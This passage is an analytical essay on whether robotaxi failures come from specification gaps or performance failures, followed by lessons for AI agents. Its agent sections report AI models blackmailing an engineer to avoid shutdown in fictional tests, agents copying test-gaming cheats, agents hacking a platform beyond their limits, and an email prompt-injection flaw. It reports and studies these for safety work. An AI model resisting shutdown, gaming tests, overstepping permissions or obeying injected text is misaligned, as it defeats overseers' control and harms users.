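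| Fire truck in San Francisco, 2023 | Performance failure | Missing response |
| Pedestrian dragged in San Francisco, 2023 | Missing situation, missing response, performance failure | Unresolved priority |
| Towed pickup in Phoenix, 2023 | Performance failure | Missing situation |
| Utility pole in Phoenix, 2024 | Missing situation or missing response | Performance failure |
| School buses, fall 2025 | Unresolved priority, performance failure | None |
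| Power cut in San Francisco, 2025 | Missing response | Performance failure |
| School bus in Austin, January 2026 | Performance failure | Missing response |
| Freeway ramps in Phoenix, April 2026 | Performance failure | Missing situation |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Missing response | Unresolved priority, performance failure |
| Freeway lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Unresolved priority | Performance failure |
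| Officer hidden from view (2026 recall) | Missing response | Performance failure |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Missing situation | Performance failure |
| Coned-off freeway lanes, November 9, 2026 | Performance failure | Unresolved priority |

Whether gaps account for most of these 17 entries depends on the definition.

| Number of entries with a specification gap | Missing situations and responses only | Unresolved priorities and unenforced limits included |
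|---|---|---|
| Best-supported labels | 7 of 17 (41%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |
| Every doubt resolved against a gap | 2 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Every doubt resolved in favor of a gap | 13 of 17 | 17 of 17 |

Gaps in the requirements account for a minority of the 17 entries under the narrow definition and a majority under the broader one. Unpublished facts could change the count even more than the choice of definition does, putting it anywhere from 2 to 13 under the narrow definition alone. Performance failures are among the best-supported labels in 8 entries, so they are about as common as narrowly defined gaps.

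The percentages also depend on whether repeated events are counted separately. Several entries cover more than one event, such as the 16 collisions with barriers and the 12 school bus citations that Waymo tied to its defect. Counting each event separately, but the power cut as one, gives 57 events. Narrowly defined gaps account for 7 of these (12 percent) and broadly defined gaps for 28 (49 percent). If all the barrier collisions turned out to be missing responses, the narrow count would rise to 23 (40 percent).

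These incidents give little support to the idea that the gaps lie in training data. In Tempe, the gap was in a rule for discarding an object's history. On 5th Street in San Francisco, it was partly in a post-collision procedure, and in the power cut it was in a plan for remote assistance. People had designed all three, much as they design conventional software. The Williston crash is the only entry for which investigators described the training images, and it is best classified as a case of an unenforced limit.

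The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the same crashes differently. It attributes the Tempe death to a breakdown between perception and action, made worse by weak oversight. It attributes Tesla's Autopilot crashes to failures of perception and planning in edge cases, combined with drivers' misunderstanding of the system's limits. Neither description is wrong, but a tally of causes based on this survey would include few missing requirements.

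### What the larger datasets record

The 17 entries are a small, non-random sample. Much larger collections exist. NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automation since 2021, and California has collected reports of collisions and disengagements for longer. Researchers have mostly used these reports to study what happened in each crash rather than why the software behaved as it did.

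*Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's coding of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 through June 2025. The automated vehicle was stationary in about 60 percent of the crashes that happened with the system engaged. In 97 percent of the 446 rear-end crashes, the other vehicle ran into the automated one.

In *Rise of the machines*, an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 crashes and judged who contributed most to each. They named the automated vehicle as the primary contributor in 52 crashes and as a possible one in 25 more, about 10 percent of the total. Most reported crashes may therefore involve no failure by the automated vehicle. For the rest, the coding identifies a sideswipe or a collision with a fixed object but doesn't show whether the developers had required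 the car to avoid it. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025), which looks for conditions that tend to occur together in 2,703 federal reports, doesn't show this either.

Disengagement reports come closer to identifying causes. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, sorted California's reports from 2022 and 2023.

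| Category | Share of disengagements with a known cause |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 24% |
| Planning | 21% |
| System, including hardware | 17% |
| Perception | 17% |
| Control | 11% |
| Localization | 9% |
| Causes outside the driving system | 1% |

The most common specific problem was wrongly predicting how another road user would behave. Cars constantly make such predictions, which suggests that many failures occur in ordinary traffic. But a car can also predict wrongly because its developers never considered a certain kind of movement, as may have happened with the towed pickup. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories generally describe functional insufficiencies rather than root causes. ISO 21448 uses that term for both gaps in the specification and performance failures. Human drivers started 86 percent of the disengagements on average, sometimes only out of caution.

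Missy Cummings's study of more than 200 crashes of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars between December 2021 and November 2023 comes closest to separating unspecified situations from performance failures. According to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025), the car detected an object that wasn't there in about half of the crashes and failed to detect a real one in 10 percent. Both are performance failures, so on these figures they would account for a clear majority. Unexpected actions by other road users caused nearly a third. In some of these, the car detected a vehicle backing out of a driveway but neither slowed down nor honked, which looks more like a missing response.

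The figure for nonexistent objects is hard to reconcile with other evidence. If braking for phantom objects caused half of all crashes, many of the cars hit from behind should have been slowing down. Wiacek found that 78 percent of driverless cars hit from behind were already stationary and only 9 percent were decelerating. Some of the stationary cars could have stopped for a phantom object, but cars also stop for red lights and traffic jams. Teoh and colleagues estimate that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymo cars 40 percent less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers, although the estimate is imprecise. Cummings's study covers other companies and an earlier period, so phantom braking may have been common in some fleets but not in Waymo's.

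No published study appears to have sorted a representative sample of failures into specification gaps and performance failures. This would require access to the cars' hardware and software, which outsiders lack.

### How often failures do harm

Waymo's driverless cars crash less often per mile than human drivers, though crash rates don't show whether unspecified situations cause most failures. Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Companies had to report even trivial contact in those years, so the researchers counted only crashes they judged a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in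 San Francisco, and it was slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo analyzed more than 270 million miles through June 2026. Its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The company chose the benchmark, but the independent study found a similar 81 percent reduction in injury crashes.

Part of the difference in injuries comes from empty cars rather than driving skill. Nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang (2026) estimates in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap between automated and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone.

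Cummings's study seems to contradict these results. It put Waymo at about 1,000 crashes per 100 million miles, compared with 224 for the average human driver. The reporting threshold could explain the difference. Teoh and colleagues judged that only 18 percent of Waymo's reported crashes were serious enough that a person might have called the police. Eighteen percent of Cummings's figure is about 180 crashes per 100 million miles, slightly below the human rate. This is only a rough check because the two studies cover different periods.

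Low crash rates are compatible with either side of the argument about gaps. Waymo's figure of 841 injury crashes avoided, at a reduction of 82 percent, implies that its human benchmark predicted

841 / 0.82 ≈ 1,026

injury crashes, of which about 185 happened. Those 185 could all have been due to specification gaps, or to performance failures, or to other drivers. They also barely overlap with the incidents in the table, since the published accounts of the Waymo entries mention no crash injuries. The recalls document defects that the company could describe and fix, whereas the injuries came mostly from crashes that never led to a recall.

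### How the public record is skewed

Dramatic events attract attention whether or not they are typical, and press coverage is a poor guide even to how many collisions happen in a given period. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared 75 autonomous vehicle incidents reported in the news with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The correlation between the two over time was only 0.123, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together.

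Recalls also overrepresent gaps in the requirements, because a company has to describe a defect that repeats under stated conditions. It can do this for a car that may enter a flooded road at higher speeds, but not for a detector that misses one pedestrian in a million for no identifiable reason. Suppose a fleet has 700 performance failures and 300 failures caused by gaps. If 1 percent of the performance failures and 5 percent of the gap failures lead to an investigation or recall, the public record will contain 7 performance failures and 15 gap failures. Gaps would account for 68 percent of the record but only 30 percent of all failures.

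Companies write most of the accounts, and their wording affects how others classify a crash. Jang used a language model to classify 2,450 federal crash reports from the companies' descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other party. The model classified only seven of them that way, even though it was instructed to use only the points of contact. In 18 percent of the crashes with an airbag deployment, the description didn't mention the airbag, so companies can't be relied on to mention a missing requirement either. Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had some text blacked out, and companies had blacked out some descriptions entirely. In California, Khan and colleagues found distinct descriptions in only 4 percent of disengagement reports.

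The way a failure was fixed also doesn't reliably show what caused it. Seegers and colleagues cite a second study, of 221 bugs in robotics software, in which failures often involved several components even when developers fixed them by changing a single file.

Hindsight probably inflates the number of gaps reviewers find, since a missing requirement looks obvious after a crash. A fairer test would be to show reviewers the pre-crash requirements and a mix of situations that the cars had handled well or badly, then ask which situations the requirements covered. If reviewers also found gaps for situations the cars had handled well, a gap would be weak evidence of what caused a crash.

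Investigators also find more causes when they look harder. The Tempe and 5th Street incidents have the fullest public records, and each has three labels. The other entries have thin records and mostly one label each, so some may have had causes that nobody published.

A count of failures is also hard to interpret without knowing how often cars met each situation. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department took place around the Tenderloin, a small district with some of the city's heaviest demand for emergency services. The cars may have behaved no worse there than elsewhere but met more fire engines. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that federal crash reports cannot establish relative risk because they do not measure exposure. Waymo publishes its mileage, but comparing gaps in requirements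 with performance failures would require more specific data, such as the number of flooded roads, hand signals and coned-off lanes that its cars have met.

### Networks trained end to end

The discussion so far assumes that analysts can, in principle, distinguish specification from performance. This becomes harder when a single network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, because it has no separate components whose requirements they could check. Outsiders also lose a way to identify errors. Fu and colleagues compared the street with the car's display, which works only if the display shows what the driving software relies on.

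The distinction still makes sense for the car as a whole. When a network learns by imitating human drivers, one can ask whether a perfect imitator would have behaved correctly. If the recorded drivers roll through stop signs, a perfect imitator would too, so the flaw is in the behavior specified by the data. If the drivers stop but the network does not, the flaw is in the network's performance.

This test is hardest to apply to rare situations, because coverage is a matter of degree. Suppose that a network's error rate in a kind of situation falls with the number n of similar examples in its training data:

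error rate = 0.4 / √(n + 1)

With no examples of a situation, the network makes an error 40 percent of the time. With 10 examples the rate is 12 percent, with 1,000 it is 1.3 percent, and with 100,000 it is 0.13 percent. The first case is clearly a missing situation and the last a performance failure, but no point on the curve separates the two. An analyst would have to pick a cutoff, and the number of gaps counted would depend on that choice.

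Unspecified responses are a more plausible cause of these failures than unspecified situations. More recordings can teach a network to recognize floodwater, but developers still have to choose how the car should respond to water of unknown depth. If they don't, the network learns its response from the recorded drivers, including those who drove through and were lucky. Similarly, Texas law specifies what a car should do near a stopped school bus, however the car learned to drive. A company that trains its software end to end can still write such requirements for the vehicle and test against them.

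### The best case for each side

The best reason to expect unspecified situations to cause most failures is the way companies release software. Once developers have thought of a situation, they can write a test for it and hold back any version that does badly. A released version has passed these tests, so its failures should come disproportionately from situations developers didn't anticipate. This effect should grow as fleets mature, because frequent errors produce the most data and are the easiest to fix through training. The argument doesn't depend on the disputed history of requirements in conventional software.

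The school bus and freeway incidents weaken this argument, because they involved situations already on Waymo's list. A limited set of tests can miss a failure that occurs once in several thousand encounters, but a large fleet will still experience that failure regularly.

The best objection to the claim is that it is very hard to disprove. Unless analysts fix the level of description beforehand, they can blame any error on examples missing from the data. When the level is fixed at how the car behaves toward a broad kind of object or place, about half of the entries include performance failures, even though recalls probably overrepresent gaps in the requirements.

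The evidence indicates that specification gaps contribute to a large share of the publicly documented failures of learned driving systems, but not that they cause most failures. Their share may well be rising in mature fleets, although no public data show this.

Khan and colleagues describe a comparable study of human drivers by NHTSA's researchers, who reviewed each of 1,183 crash reports from the early 1990s. After weighting the cases to resemble crashes nationwide, the researchers attributed 44 percent of crashes to drivers who failed to recognize a hazard and 23 percent to bad decisions. A similar study of robotaxis would need a random sample of failures, including ones that hurt nobody, along with the requirements and a description of the training data from before each failure. Only the companies have that material, but NHTSA can demand at least some of it in a defect investigation.

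## What do these incidents teach about general-purpose AI agents?

Outsiders know even less about the failures of general-purpose AI agents, which are language models that plan and carry out a series of steps with tools such as a browser, an email account or a programming environment. Developers can specify an agent's behavior less completely than a car's, because users can ask an agent for almost anything. Several experts on automated driving and software safety think their fields hold lessons for AI in general, though not everyone accepts the comparison.

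### Who makes the comparison

Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, made the most direct case in 2023. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, she wrote that the AI in cars rests on the same principles as ChatGPT, since both guess what comes next from past examples. She drew five lessons:

1. Automation replaces operators' errors with programmers' errors.
2. Failures are hard to predict.
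3. Statistical estimates are no substitute for judgment under uncertainty.
4. Models need maintenance as the world changes.
5. A sensible response by one machine, such as stopping, can cause trouble for a whole city.

Cummings, in *Deploying AI*, a set of slides, offers the same five lessons for "any kind of algorithmic decision maker."

Her description of language models as guessing machines that can't cope with missing information is out of date, since agents now do research and engineering with little human direction. The lessons about maintenance and system-wide effects don't depend on that description. For example, Cruise blamed the collision with an articulated bus, described earlier, on a model that treated the bus as one of normal length. An agent that has learned how one company's software works could make a similar mistake at another company. She still objects to generative AI in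 weapons and nuclear reactors because it can answer the same question differently each time (*Missy Cummings strives to make self-driving cars safer*, Physics Today, 2026).

Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations* takes the opposite view, that driving is fundamentally different from putting words into sentences because it risks the lives of everyone on the road. That objection applies more to a chatbot than to an agent that can run commands on a hospital's computers.

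Others compare AI with ordinary software. On the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, a speaker who appears to be Koopman recalls a room booked under the last name "Jr." because a computer took the last word of his name for his surname. He blames things the designers "just didn't think of." In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe applied Nancy Leveson's work to AI and argued that engineers can't make an AI system safe by improving the model alone, because hazards also depend on how and where people use the system.

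None of them claims that particular driving incidents predict particular agent failures. The four parallels below are more specific, and each is based on evidence from 2025 or 2026.

### An operating domain that grew

A driverless taxi has an operational design domain, the set of conditions it is designed to drive in, even if its software sometimes fails to keep the car within it. General-purpose AI agents seldom have a comparable boundary. The same model may answer a history question and later manage a server.

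Anthropic's Claude 4 models show what can happen when models are used in ways their training didn't cover. In tests using fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, as did other companies' models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that gaps in safety training were largely responsible. Nearly all of that training had consisted of chat without tools, which was enough while people mostly used the models for chat, but the tests gave the models tools and a goal to pursue.

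One experiment supports this explanation. Adding descriptions of tools to existing training exercises substantially reduced misbehavior in the tests, even though the tools were no help with the requests. The requests themselves had not changed, so the training data seems to have lacked settings where tools are available, much as a car's requirements can omit a driving situation.

Cummings wants regulators to define operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits based on them. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models restricts what an agent tries to do, but not the conditions under which it works. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), a model must stay within the bounds its operator sets and may not expand its goals, and any agent it delegates work to must respect at least the same limits.

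A written boundary can also go unenforced, as Tesla's did, so technical restrictions are more dependable. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and running their tools in isolated environments called sandboxes. An agent without permission to send email can't send a bad one, just as a Waymo car can't enter a closed freeway lane if the company keeps it off freeways.

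### What happens after an error

Cruise's car detected a collision and then made it worse, because it was not designed to respond adequately to a person underneath it. Agents can also compound an early mistake over many steps, and an agent that detects its mistake still needs a way to decide what to do next.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with AI agents that wrote code. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. The agent could pass the test only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. In some experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' submissions and whether each was accepted.

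In one experiment, 96 percent of agents copied a teammate's cheat when the record showed it as accepted. When the record also stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 percent still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats also cheated. The second result is weaker evidence of copying, because about a third of agents in a different experiment cheated before seeing any teammate's work.

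The procedure in these experiments included detecting and rejecting a cheat but left the working code where other agents could copy it. A better response might be to remove the code and bring in a new agent. Within one conversation, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 percent.

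Discarding history therefore seems to help here, whereas in Tempe it kept Uber's car from detecting that a pedestrian was crossing. A useful requirement has to specify what to keep after an error, such as a warning that the test is faulty, and what to discard, such as a working method of cheating.

### Finishing the task or keeping the rule

Waymo's cars drove past school buses because their software ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped. An agent can similarly rank finishing its task above obeying a restriction. OpenAI has disclosed several incidents in which its agents overstepped their limits. In one, in July 2026, about 700 agents hacked the platform Hugging Face.

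In Vaid's experiments, a single sentence in the instructions could change the apparent ranking. Agents working alone with an empty record cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Agents working in teams with an empty record and without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Both groups had the same rule against cheating. The added sentence was true and seems harmless. Waymo's new prediction method probably also seemed harmless before it was used around a school bus.

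According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), Microsoft's draft code requires a model to regard any violation of the code as a failure, so the model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works.

Much will depend on how training scores an honest failure. Suppose that a completed task earns V points, a violation that the grader catches earns nothing, and an honest report that the task can't be done within the rules earns h. If the grader catches a fraction d of violations, cheating on an impossible task has the higher expected score when

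(1 − d) · V > h

With V = 100 and d = 0.9, cheating earns 10 points on average, even though every violation the grader catches counts as a failure and earns nothing. If an honest failure also earns nothing, training will favor cheating. Honest reports of failure therefore have to earn more than 10 points. But if they earn too much, agents may give up on hard tasks they could have finished, which resembles a car braking for harmless objects.

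### Fixes that stay close to the test

Anthropic's attempts to stop the misbehavior described above are the clearest parallel to patching a fleet. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and tested whether they would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Misbehavior in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
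| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with good behavior | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | About 1% |

The advice dataset was the least like the tests because the AI in it only gave advice and had no tools. It was about one twenty-eighth the size of the larger set, yet training on it matched the larger set's results on the tests and gave better results on a separate, broader assessment of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests lowered the test scores but did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits.

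A fix can pass the test that prompted it without solving the wider problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the blackmail tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in them. In situations far from its training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. By nearly eliminating the blackmail, the narrow fix also removed some of the evidence that a problem remained.

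The results fit the earlier point that a stored driving case lacks a scope and a reason. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide further support from an experiment in which models studied documents about a written specification before being trained on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values depending on which specification they had studied first, so the examples alone did not determine what the models learned.

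However, Anthropic and its research fellows ran these experiments, and the tests are fictional. Well-reasoned answers seem to have mattered at least as much to the advice dataset's success as the choice of situation. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehavior rose to 19 percent.

Agents have an advantage over cars here. A developer can write down why a rule exists and train an agent's language model on the explanation, whereas a driving network usually learns from recordings that contain no reasons.

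### Attackers and open-ended tasks

Nobody set out to cause any of the 17 driving incidents counted earlier, but agents routinely read text written by strangers, some of whom are attackers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* cites EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025 and has since been patched. An attacker could send a specially written email that made the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

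A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, so an agent can mistake a sentence in an email for a request from its user. An automated car may misread a billboard, but that doesn't normally change the car's destination.

Attackers also undermine the main argument for learning from experience. The calculations for driving fleets assumed that each type of situation turns up at random, so any type still undiscovered after many miles must be rare. An attacker can search for one of those types and reproduce it a thousand times a day, so a long record without incidents is much weaker evidence for an agent than for a car.

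An agent's tasks are also harder to list than a car's. Every driving task comes down to choosing a path and a speed, and a bystander can often tell whether the car should have stopped. An instruction to an agent, such as "Clean up my inbox", could mean archiving old messages or deleting them. The developer, the business that runs the agent, and the user each write part of the specification, and the user's part is often a single sentence. When something goes wrong, any of the three may have left out the relevant requirement.

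Hazard analysis may transfer to agents better than a list of situations does. A developer can't foresee everything an agent will find in an inbox, but can require it to ask before permanently deleting anything. An agent can also usually stop to ask more safely than a car can stop on a freeway, though an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files can leave them in a worse state than before.

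### Breaking a known rule

A car that drives into a closed lane has usually failed to recognize the closure or given it the wrong priority. But an AI agent can break a rule that is written in its instructions and that it could repeat on request, so a gap in the specification doesn't explain that failure.

Vaid's results on the spread of cheating are good evidence of this, because every agent's instructions contained the rule. Seeing one accepted cheat in the record raised the rate of cheating from 44 to 96 percent for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9 to 86 percent for another, gpt-4.1. It was possible to follow the rule, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

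The word "accepted" could amount to a second, conflicting rule, which would make this an unresolved priority. That probably explains part of the effect, since agents often cited the acceptance as their reason. But cheating also spread where nothing was labeled accepted. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbors' code, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

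Another experiment comes close to measuring how much a missing statement mattered. Vaid acknowledged in a note added to the record that the test was faulty. Copying fell by about half in two models, from 86 to 44 percent and from 61 to 32 percent, but only from 95 to 81 percent in gpt-5.6-luna. Many agents still cheated with both the rule and the explanation in view.

By the test of flawless execution, the agents' cheating is a performance failure. It is an unusual one because, unlike a detector that mistakes a sofa for a shadow, the agents were able to do what was required. Longer requirements are unlikely to stop the cheating. Warnings from honest teammates worked better in some conditions. In a group of 80 agents, one warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But after a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82 percent of agents still cheated despite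 a warning.

The experiments covered only programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They show that agents can break a stated rule and that the behavior can spread, but not how often either happens in ordinary use.

### Counting failures without miles

Driving has a fairly clear idea of a collision and a natural measure of exposure, the mile. Agents have neither. Suppose that an agent takes 200 steps to complete a task and makes a harmful error in one step out of 10,000. The chance of at least one such error per task is

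1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02

"One error in 10,000" and "one in 50" therefore describe the same agent, and a company could publish whichever sounds better. Neither figure measures how much harm an error does. Two cars that hit a pole at 8 mph have had similar accidents, but an agent that deletes a payroll database does far more harm than one that deletes a draft.

Vehicles also have a regulator that can require a recall. A company that hosts its own agent can update it as quickly as Waymo updates its fleet, but it can't update copies of a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

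### What an incident report would need

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report some incidents. New York's RAISE Act will also require them to report some incidents when it takes effect in January 2027. The deadlines below for both laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Report | What triggers it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
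| Vehicle recall report | The manufacturer decides that a safety defect exists | Five working days |
| SB 53, California | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act, New York | A critical safety incident at a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours |

New York has the shortest deadline, but faster reports aren't necessarily more informative. Under SB 53, a developer has to give the incident's date, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. A vehicle recall report also has to describe the defect and the remedy, and those descriptions supplied most of the evidence about missing requirements in the Waymo incidents.

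California's reporting threshold is also high. The state's definition of an incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade control. Of the 17 driving incidents, 12 caused no reported injuries, so a threshold based on injury would not have required companies to report the flooded road, the school buses or the closed freeway lanes. SB 53 also exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries. Outsiders therefore could not check a company's account of a cause, though they sometimes can with a recall.

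To reveal a missing requirement, a report on an agent incident would need at least the following:

- the instructions and permissions that applied to the agent, as they stood before the incident
- what the developer had expected the agent to do in such a situation, if anyone had written it down
- roughly how many similar cases the training and test data contained
- a log of what the agent did and what it had read, including messages from other agents
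- what the remedy changed, and which other situations it covers
- how many similar tasks the agent had completed without trouble

The agent's own explanation would be a poor substitute for this list. Vaid cites research showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out the real causes of its behavior.

Reruns would be better evidence, and they are easier for agents than for cars. Uber's rerun of the Tempe crash couldn't show which of many software changes would have saved Elaine Herzberg. A developer can often restore an agent's files and messages, add one sentence to its instructions and run the same task a hundred times. If the new sentence stops the behavior, its absence was probably part of the cause. If the agent still does the same thing, the main cause is something else. Reruns are most informative soon after an incident, before the developer retires the model or the websites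 it used change.
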